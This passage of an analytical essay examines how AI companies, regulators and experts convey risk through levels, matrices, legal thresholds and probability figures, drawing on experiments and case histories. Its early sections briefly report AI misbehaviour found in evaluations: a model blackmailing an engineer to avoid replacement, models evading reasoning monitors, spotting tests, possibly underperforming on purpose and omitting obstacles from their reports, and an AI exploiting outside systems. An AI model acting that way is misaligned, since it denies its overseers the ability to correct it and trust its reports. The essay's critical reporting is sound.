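Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get ASL-3 protections. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded them. Participants who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It therefore tightened its security and added stronger filters against weapons-related requests.

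A reader who saw only "ASL-3" would learn that Anthropic had strengthened these protections, but not whether Opus 4 could help an amateur build a weapon, which Anthropic didn't know either. The level also didn't reflect a finding in the same system card that, in a staged scenario, Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company "decided to treat" the product as High for biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Precaution is sensible when missing a dangerous ability would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary filter. But a level assigned despite doubt looks the same as one assigned on firm evidence, just as Ruth's and Sam's estimates of 10% looked the same.

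A company in doubt about a model doesn't always assign it a higher risk level. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It left the model below the threshold and published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. The report was probably more informative than a higher level would have been, but someone following only the levels would have seen no change.

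The results that worry overseers most may not affect any risk level. InfoQ reports that GPT-6 Astra's system card describes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the next version's card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That version was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, and Mowshowitz worries that this may explain the slightly lower scores on some of the biology tests. OpenAI's framework lists such deliberate underperformance as a subject for research but assigns it no risk level.

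### Cox's objection to risk matrices

These levels mostly leave out how likely harm is. An older method, the risk matrix, is meant to include it, using a grid with probability along one side, severity along the other, and a rating such as Low, Medium or High in each cell. Companies, armies and hospitals use these grids to decide which hazards to deal with first. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that they can rank hazards in the wrong order.

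A simple risk matrix might have cut-offs at a probability of 10% and at 1,000 deaths. A hazard is Low if it falls below both cut-offs, Medium if it exceeds only one, and High if it exceeds both.

| Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 900 | 81 | Low |
| 11% | 10 | 1.1 | Medium |
| 9% | 1 million | 90,000 | Medium |
| 11% | 1,100 | 121 | High |

The hazard in the first row has 90,000 expected deaths but gets a lower rating than the one in the second row, which has 121. An official who dealt with the High hazard first would leave the deadlier one until later. The two Medium hazards differ in expected deaths by a factor of about 80,000.

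Changing the cut-offs would move these errors without removing them. Hazards with the same expected loss lie on a curve, because a lower probability can offset a higher death toll, but the cells of a matrix have straight edges. A finer grid follows the curve more closely but never matches it exactly.

Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe hazards are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are. In one of his examples, severity runs from 0 to 1, the cut-offs for severity and probability are both 0.5, and each hazard's probability is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity and probability of 0.375 has an expected loss of 0.14 and is rated Low. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a probability of 0.65 has an expected loss of only 0.065 but is rated Medium. Every Medium hazard in this example has a smaller expected loss than every Low one, so ranking the hazards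 at random would be better than using the matrix.

A matrix can still get the biggest differences right. In the table's matrix, anything rated High has at least 100 expected deaths and anything rated Low has fewer than 100, so a High hazard is always worse than a Low one. The ranking errors all involve hazards rated Medium. Cox treats this reliable ordering of High above Low as a minimum requirement for a matrix, and some matrices in use don't meet it.

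AI companies' risk levels avoid some of these errors because each category mostly measures one thing, ability. The problem with the two Medium hazards is worse, however, because the top level has no upper limit. OpenAI describes the GPT-6.2 models as its most capable yet for cybersecurity tasks, but they have the same Critical rating as GPT-6 Astra, and so will a model ten times better. The levels also ignore exposure, so a Critical model that only 50 vetted engineers can use has the same rating as one open to the public.

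### Tiers and thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. But legislators set its risk tiers by listing uses, and nobody calculates either quantity for a particular AI system.

The top tier is banned and includes scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. The high-risk tier includes software that sorts job applications, marks exams or assesses creditworthiness, and its makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Systems in the next tier have a duty of openness. Chatbot users, for example, must be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. Most other software has no new duties under the tiers.

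The same model can therefore be high-risk when an employer uses it to choose candidates and minimal-risk when a cinema uses it to recommend films. "High-risk" in the Act is also unrelated to "High" at OpenAI. A program that sorts CVs can treat thousands of people unfairly, but it is very unlikely to kill anyone.

A maker can exempt a system on the high-risk list from the high-risk tier by judging that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

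Under a separate rule, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the model's maker must notify the European Commission, test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

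A company can estimate computing power before training starts, and the figure is harder to argue about than "many hardened systems". But it is only an indirect sign of ability, and ability is only part of risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that rivalled the best American ones on many tests when it came out in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the same rule of thumb, a third of the threshold. The Act allows for exceptions, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the maker of a model above it can argue that it isn't one.

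California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ is covered by EU law but not by California's. The California law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. An attack that killed 200 people would qualify, but it would fall well short of what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines as severe harm.

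On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document separate from its Preparedness Framework, to show how it complies with the European and Californian rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds. Companies that sign the European code of practice for general-purpose models must also define their own tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached.

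### Do levels commit anyone to anything?

The best argument for levels is still that, unlike a p(doom), they commit a company to a response in advance.

OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 supports this argument. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Many tasks involving Astra were also waiting for more secure computer systems. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI accepted these delays and the extra computing before it was sure that Astra was Critical.

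The level wasn't OpenAI's only stated reason for slowing down, though. The company also cites an incident in which its AI exploited systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI also hadn't settled its response in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the 2025 revision, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't worked out what to do at Critical and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI wrote many of the detailed rules that August, after the level had become relevant, and said it would revise the framework again.

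The 2025 revision also loosened the restrictions tied to the risk levels. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk. Under the revision, it could release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

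Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026. Its first policy had committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It replaced this with a promise that depends on its competitors. Anthropic will now delay a "highly capable" model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

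The promise doesn't cover a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation and may well be the most likely. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That could be true, and a pledge that makes the world less safe isn't worth keeping. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Outsiders will usually know even less, so nobody can check the promise and it does little to bind the company.

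The timing also weakens the case for levels, because a level can't commit a company in advance if the company can replace it when models get close. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's job. The new policy has no threshold at that point. Its threshold for automated research is met when AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is probably the cause. If effective scale normally grows ninefold each year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth. There is no evidence that Anthropic raised the threshold because a model was about to cross it, and its Risk Reports and separate threshold for sabotage cover some of the same dangers.

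Anthropic has since revised the new threshold twice. The July 2026 version clarifies that the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. The definition also determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when the promise to delay can apply and when some Risk Reports must go to outside reviewers.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds, and called this a "moving goalpost". Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents support the finding for those two companies.

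A company could also commit to a rule based on a probability, such as stopping when the estimated chance of a global catastrophe exceeds one in 10,000 a year. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation use numerical targets of this kind. For AI, such an estimate would be far easier to dispute than a test of whether a model can break into a browser, which is a good reason to prefer thresholds of ability for now. But either kind of commitment is only as strong as its rule, and at present each company writes its own rule, decides whether a model has triggered it and can change it. The European Union's computing threshold is a much cruder measure of danger, but AI companies can't rewrite it.

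## Experiments: how officials and the public respond to risk figures

Researchers have tested how officials and the public respond to risk figures, but the experiments on officials described here used hostage rescues, foreign politics and school meals, and the experiments on AI tested members of the public. Predicting how a minister would respond to a p(doom) of 10% therefore means extrapolating from experiments on other topics or other people, which is safer for some results than for others.

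### Words or percentages

In 1961 President Kennedy asked his senior military advisers about a plan for Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves they put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*.

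People who distrust percentages worry instead that a number makes a guess look like a measurement, which was Shendruk's concern about Hubinger's 10%. If they are right, officials should be more willing to act on a percentage than on an equivalent word. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 208 students at the National War College in Washington, most of them experienced military officers. Each student read three fictional proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. The researchers randomly gave some students probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others the matching percentages, such as 65%. The students then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, their support for each proposal and for waiting until they had more information.

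The students' average support for the proposals was 0.10 points lower with percentages than with words, a difference that chance could easily explain. Support fell clearly in only one of the nine versions of the proposals, a hostage rescue with middling odds, where it was 0.92 points lower. With nine comparisons, there is roughly a one-in-three chance of getting at least one such result by luck. But the researchers also gave this version to 199 students at Air University, another military college, and support there was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words. Support for waiting was 4.11 with percentages and 3.14 with words. Both differences are about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary), a moderate effect. Among 1,458 members of the public surveyed online, percentages lowered support by an average of 0.45 points.

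Friedman and colleagues don't know why percentages made people more cautious. Perhaps some people who read "likely" took it to mean a probability above 65%, which would be the same mistake Kennedy made. More caution isn't always an improvement, since an official who waits for better information may lose the chance to rescue the hostages.

For AI, this is fairly good evidence that a percentage doesn't always rush officials into action. It doesn't show which AI policy they would prefer, because caution could mean delaying the release of a powerful model or delaying restrictions on AI companies, depending on which is proposed. The experiment also used probabilities of 50% to 80% for the main events, and officials may respond quite differently to a 2% chance of a global catastrophe.

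### When officials supply the number

The War College students did have trouble when they had to produce percentages themselves. The researchers asked them how likely it was that statements about world affairs were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some students answered in percentages, and others chose one of seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers converted every answer to the same seven values.

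The students' answers in percentages had 14% more error on the Brier score than answers in phrases, and a similar online test found 11% more. Other ways of converting the phrases reduced the gap among the students to between 6% and 11%. The students who used percentages gave more extreme answers, averaging 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used phrases. This excess certainty accounts for the whole gap in accuracy and came mainly from the weakest forecasters. In the better half, there was no clear difference between percentages and phrases.

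A minister who reads a percentage may become more careful, while an adviser who has to state one may become overconfident. Training seems to help with overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements of uncertainty. But training works best when people can check their answers against the truth. Officials can learn from questions about Russia's economy that "95% sure" should mean being right 19 times out of 20, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to practise on.

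### What coarse categories throw away

Replacing percentages with words or levels also loses information. In their paper on precision, Friedman and colleagues measured the loss using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a broader category and recalculated the Brier score. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%.

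The table gives the increase in error. The first three percentage columns are averages across questions, and the last is the superforecasters' figure for the median question.

| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, as US intelligence now defines them | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% | 10% |
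| Three | 12% | 6% | 236% | 55% |
| Two | 31% | 15% | 562% | 142% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original errors were so small. Suppose one of them gives 98% to something that then happens. Rounding this to 83% makes the error 69 times as large, although both forecasts favored the correct outcome. A few questions like this raise the average far above the median, so a writer could correctly say that rounding to two categories increased the superforecasters' error by 562% (the average) or by 142% (the median).

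The first row gives some support to simple levels, since ordinary forecasters lose almost no accuracy when their forecasts are rounded to seven well-chosen categories. The American intelligence scale does better than seven equal categories because its lowest category stops at 5%, which helps distinguish rare events from merely unlikely ones. The lowest equal category runs from zero to 14%, so the LEAP experts' 0.3% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 and the AI models' 12.3% chance by 2100 would both be rounded to its midpoint, 7%.

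The effect of rounding such low figures on accuracy depends on who made them. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's account of the research, Friedman said that precision helped especially with very rare events. This was true for the superforecasters, whose average Brier error in the lowest category of the equal scale rose by 86% when their forecasts were rounded. For the whole group, the Brier error in that category rose by 3.4% on average but fell slightly on the median question. On the logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily, rounding improved the group's forecasts. Most people who give a p(doom) have no forecasting record, so the result for the whole group is probably the better guide to whether the decimals in their answers add accuracy.

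The tournament's forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average. They show that people can make finer distinctions than "likely" and "unlikely" when they get news and can revise their answers. That is weak evidence that anyone can tell a 5% risk of extinction by 2100 from a 10% one. The results apply even less to OpenAI's High and Critical levels, which describe what a model can do. Replacing those labels with probabilities would require an extra estimate that nobody has made. But if a company has measured something, such as the number of systems a model broke into, publishing the measurement beside the level preserves detail that the level alone leaves out.

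The rounding exercise overstates how well words convey probabilities, because it assumes that every reader knows the range each word stands for, and readers often don't. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. But in a 2014 study of people in 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took the panel's terms to mean something closer to 50% than its scientists intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the word.

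Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used people's answers to work out what each probability phrase already meant to them, and built scales from those meanings. People understood these scales better than the official ones used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence. An AI company could similarly ask journalists and officials what they think "Critical" means before putting it in a policy.

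### Officials and wide margins of error

A percentage or a median can leave out how uncertain the forecaster is. Adding a range helps only if readers take its width into account. If two studies find the same effect but one has a much wider margin of error, a careful reader should change their mind less in response to that one.

Bayes' rule gives the weight a reader should put on a new study. If the reader's beliefs and the study's errors both follow a bell curve, that weight is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the reader's existing belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study then finds 4 points. If the study's standard deviation is 0.5, its weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, and the official should now expect 3.6 points. If the study's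 standard deviation is 2, its weight is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, and the official should expect 2.4. An official who moves about as far in both cases is showing variance neglect.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how 400 people revised their estimates after seeing new evidence. They recruited participants at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank and through video interviews. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme staff and mid-level officials from governments, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of cash payments or school meals on enrolment, saw the results of two invented studies, and then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the studies' results and the width of their margins of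 error.

People seemed to underreact to the width of the margins of error, but the evidence is mixed. A direct comparison of wide and narrow margins gave a statistically clear result in only one of three versions of the analysis. In a model fitted to each person's answers, all three professional groups neglected the width, with no clear difference between them. Vivalt and Coville used that model to simulate what a typical participant would believe after six studies. The 95% range for the programme's effect would be 2.2 points wide, when it should be 3.2. Participants also gave more weight to good news than to bad, so the simulated participant expected an effect of 4.5 points instead of 4.1.

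Participants didn't ignore the margins altogether. In another part of the experiment, 308 of them used evidence from real studies to divide a sum of money between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that Vivalt and Coville would carry out one person's choice. When the margin on the cash payments was 5 points either way instead of 2, participants gave the payments 8.4 percentage points less of the money and research 5.7 points more. This shift was in the right direction, but Vivalt and Coville estimate very roughly that a correct reading of the margins would have cut the payments' share by 14.5 points.

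The policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than the researchers did and were more confident in their expectations, although they said they knew less about the subject. An official with a firm view of AI may therefore barely change it in response to a new figure, however wide or narrow the figure's range. This resistance seems more likely to carry over from school meals to AI than the exact degree to which people neglected the range, which depends on what they believed at the start.

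In a follow-up, Vivalt and Coville tested 877 people online to see whether another way of showing precision works better. Participants could offer tokens to see a study's results before guessing a programme's effect, and a good guess earned a bonus. The table compares their average offers with what the results would have been worth to someone with the same starting beliefs who followed Bayes' rule.

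| How participants learned of the study's precision | Offer for the most precise study | Offer for the least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error (95% confidence interval) | 22.4 tokens | 17.4 tokens |
| Number of people in the study | 25.9 tokens | 14.6 tokens |
| What Bayes' rule recommends | 39.8 tokens | 4.9 tokens |

Reporting sample sizes worked better than reporting margins of error, although people still valued a poor study far too much. But sample sizes can mislead readers about AI risk, because a thousand p(doom)s may all rest on the same few arguments, whereas a thousand people in a trial of school meals provide a thousand observations. Printing "2,778 researchers" beside a median shows how well the survey measured opinion, and many readers will take it as a sign of how well researchers know the risk.

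### Does a range cost trust?

Experts sometimes leave out their uncertainty because they expect to lose credibility by admitting it. Earlier research gives some support for this concern. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that in several studies between a quarter and a half of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

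van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four larger experiments online, with 4,249 people in total. Participants read a short text with a figure on a subject such as British unemployment, migration or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only the figure, others saw a range beside it, and others read a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower. The next table shows the combined change in trust compared with the figure alone, in standard deviations.

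| Addition to the figure | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A range | -0.15 | -0.03 |
| A sentence saying it could be higher or lower | -0.55 | -0.21 |

The vague sentence reduced trust several times as much as the range, which reduced it very little. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the migration figure, but not how they reacted to the added uncertainty. Calling a figure "estimated" did not reduce trust, apparently because readers didn't take the word as a sign of uncertainty.

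The researchers then tested the effect of giving a range in an article on the *BBC News* website. Some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, while others saw an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain but trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

These figures described the present or the recent past, whereas a p(doom) is a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, came closer by testing forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic. They told some of 2,309 people in Britain that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, and gave others the same forecast with a range from 371 to 1,081. The range had no clear effect on trust in the forecast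 or its producers. A vague statement of uncertainty again lowered trust in the number, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a larger experiment on hospital admissions, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in the source. The question remains open, because Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in which a range around projected COVID-19 deaths did reduce trust in scientists.

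A range may do so little harm to a forecaster's reputation partly because readers hardly use it. In the British experiment, people who saw the range from 371 to 1,081 rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only 591. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, readers barely changed how uncertain they thought it was. Together with the variance neglect among officials, this suggests that experts can add a range to an AI forecast without much risk to their reputation, but shouldn't expect the range alone to convey the uncertainty. They also need to explain what its width means for a decision, for instance that the top of the range would justify a restriction and the bottom wouldn't.

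These findings may not hold for AI forecasts. The top of the COVID-19 range was about three times the bottom, while Carlsmith's values for AI risk run from 1% to 40%, and readers may well distrust a range that wide. They may also trust a national statistics office more than an AI company. Hinton gives both a range and a warning that any such estimate is a wild guess. On this evidence, the warning would reduce readers' trust more than the range would, though they would be right to trust the estimate less if it really is a wild guess.

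### Warnings about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing, as critics often argue. In three online experiments, they randomly showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various harms. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. People worried more about these present problems than about catastrophe throughout.

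The size of the experiments and the random assignment make this the best evidence here on warnings about AI. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes a little too far, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public worry about just after reading headlines. Part of the complaint is about officials, who have limited time and money, so a minister who worries equally about bias and extinction could still have time for only one bill.

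Even when extinction warnings don't reduce people's other worries, they can be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from campaign and policy groups, argue that campaigns built around extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. Messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, did better in their tests. These results can help campaigners get attention, but the most persuasive message may not give people the most accurate idea of the risk.

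The audience at the Harvard book talk had chosen to hear a longer argument, and Kestin and Soares found that they left more worried and surer of their answers. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate of the risk rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among people who had known little about the subject. An hour of discussion can't have given them much evidence about how likely extinction is, so some of this confidence probably came from having heard the arguments. The researchers had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and they didn't survey the audience again a month later. They could match answers across both surveys for only 89 of the roughly 180 people who came.

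These studies tested headlines, campaign messages and a public discussion, so they don't measure the separate effect of an expert's p(doom) or a timeline median. The Harvard answers suggest that a person's figure and their view of policy are only loosely connected. Before the talk, 93% of the matched audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or more. At least 36% of the audience supported making it a global priority but put the risk below 40%. In a 2023 national poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement without having to give a probability first.

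## Case histories: what institutions did with warning levels, rankings and risk figures

The experiments recorded how people reacted in the minutes after they saw a figure. Governments, universities and companies have years to respond to one, and can change how they work or put pressure on the people who produce it. Researchers have studied these responses closely for a terror alert, a ranking of countries and a ranking of law schools, but the record for AI is much shorter.

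### The colour-coded terror alert

The United States introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. It had five levels, from green (low) to red (severe), and started at yellow, the middle one. The government's *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System* lists eight increases. All were to orange, except that the level for flights from Britain was red for three days in August 2006.

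| Date of increase | Area or industry | Days until the level returned to yellow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | Whole country | 14 |
| 7 February 2003 | Whole country | 20 |
| 17 March 2003 | Whole country | 30 |
| 20 May 2003 | Whole country | 10 |
| 21 December 2003 | Whole country | 19 |
| 1 August 2004 | Finance in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | 101 |
| 7 July 2005 | Mass transit | 36 |
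| 10 August 2006 | Aviation | Still orange in April 2011 |

Shapiro and Cohen, in *Color Bind* (2007), cite polls from 2003 in which 73% of Americans knew the current alert level but only 9% had changed their daily routines. In February 2003, when the whole country was at orange, Gallup found that 46% of women and 28% of men thought the alert applied to them personally. Inaction was reasonable, because the colour came with so little advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) lists vague warnings and a lack of specific protective measures among the system's problems.

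Local officials reacted strongly at first and then less. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert but not for later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert and then stayed at yellow because the federal government gave so few details. Shapiro and Cohen describe a steady decline in local responses, which they attribute to falling trust and a lack of money for extra security.

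Some of the distrust was about politics. President Bush's approval rating rose by an average of three points after an increase in the level, and by August 2004 about 40% of the public thought the increases were at least partly political. The gain in approval doesn't prove this, since honest warnings could have the same effect. There is better evidence for a different kind of manipulation. In February 2003, an anonymous official told reporters that the administration had lowered the level to yellow so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began without going to red. The public announcement cited a review of intelligence and the end of a Muslim pilgrimage. The level returned to orange 18 days later.

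A government task force reviewed the system in 2009, and Security Debrief reprinted its main conclusions. It found that the level went up more easily than it came down. This is understandable, because an official who lowers an alert just before an attack will be blamed, while one who leaves it in place risks very little. The task force proposed that any raised level should automatically drop after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it.

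By April 2011 the level hadn't changed for nearly five years. Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said the system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics" (The Washington Times, 2011). The replacement had two levels, and its alerts expired after two weeks unless officials renewed them. The White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) promised that each alert would summarise the threat and explain what the government was doing and how people could protect themselves. A former White House official warned that giving more detail about a plot could interfere with the investigation.

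The task force credited the old system with getting thousands of police forces, local governments and companies to plan for an attack, and half of its members wanted to keep the colours. Nobody knows whether the alerts prevented any attacks. None of the eight alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell, but an alert may deter an attacker without leaving any evidence.

OpenAI's risk levels could also stay at Critical once a model reaches it, because its more capable successors will probably be Critical too. Staff could come to treat that level as normal, even though it triggers safeguards.

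### A ranking that governments worked to climb

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report scored countries on how quickly and cheaply a firm could complete tasks such as registering, getting permits and paying taxes. The Bank published data for several years before it ranked every country in 2006. The year before, its staff had explained the appeal of a single rank: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

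Many governments wanted to rise in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, identified 26 countries whose officials discussed the ranking in English-language news in 2016. In half of them, an official had publicly committed to a target rank. Vladimir Putin, for example, wanted Russia to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. More than 50 governments had reform committees that used the Bank's indicators.

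| 2007 to 2014 | Countries with a committee | Countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank over the period | Up 11 places | Down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

The last row suggests that the committees chose reforms for their effect on the ranking. But governments that were already keen on reform were probably more likely to set up a committee, so some of the difference would surely have existed without a ranking. Doshi and colleagues also don't know when each committee started.

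Doshi and colleagues also tested whether reform accelerated in 2006, using four measures of how hard it was to start a business: the number of procedures, the days needed, the cost and the minimum capital. All four improved more after 2006 than before. After they allowed for a steady trend over time, only the first-year drops in procedures (about 2%) and cost (about 5%) stood out, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The Bank had introduced its scores and partial rankings gradually, which makes a sudden change hard to detect. Politicians' own statements are still better evidence of the ranking's influence than this test.

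Politicians often said that a better rank would attract investors. To test this, Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same economic facts about an unnamed country. Some also read that it ranked 30th, some that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw 130th were about one point less willing to recommend investing than either other group. Those who saw 30th were not clearly more willing than those who saw no rank.

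A higher rank didn't necessarily mean that businesses had an easier time. The ranking mostly measured written rules, so a government could raise its position by rewriting a rule that officials already ignored. Other researchers compared the ranking with surveys of firms and found that firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones.

### How China got its old rank back

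The ranking's influence also gave governments a reason to pressure the Bank. In October 2017, the final draft of the next edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th. Senior Chinese officials had complained for months that the ranking didn't reflect their reforms, and the Bank was in sensitive negotiations with its member countries over new capital.

The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, report that aides to the Bank's president had asked staff to recalculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. Managers rejected this for political reasons. They then considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores, but the same change would have raised other countries too. Staff finally looked for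 data points open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them. China's score rose by nearly one point, which moved it up seven places to 78th, the same rank as the year before.

Machen and colleagues say that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took charge of the effort. By the time the findings came out, Georgieva was running the International Monetary Fund. She rejected the findings, and the Fund's board kept her on after its own review. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper. They also found that for the 2020 edition, staff had changed Saudi Arabia's data to move it ahead of Jordan on a list of the most improved countries.

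In December 2020 the World Bank (2020) announced corrections to *Doing Business* data for four countries and still planned to publish the next edition. Nine months later, the World Bank (2021) discontinued the report. Its successor, *Business Ready*, has no overall ranking. Lawder's Reuters story on the 2024 launch opened with the top country in each of the new report's three categories, and Asia Times describes a complaint that the result is just a more fragmented ranking.

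The Future of Life Institute is less exposed to this kind of pressure than the Bank, because the companies it grades don't own it. But a small, defensible change could also reverse the near ties in its index, such as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The risk levels companies give their own models are more exposed. At OpenAI, the leaders who approve a Critical rating also have to accept the delays it causes, so they have a reason to want a lower rating even without outside pressure.

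### Law schools

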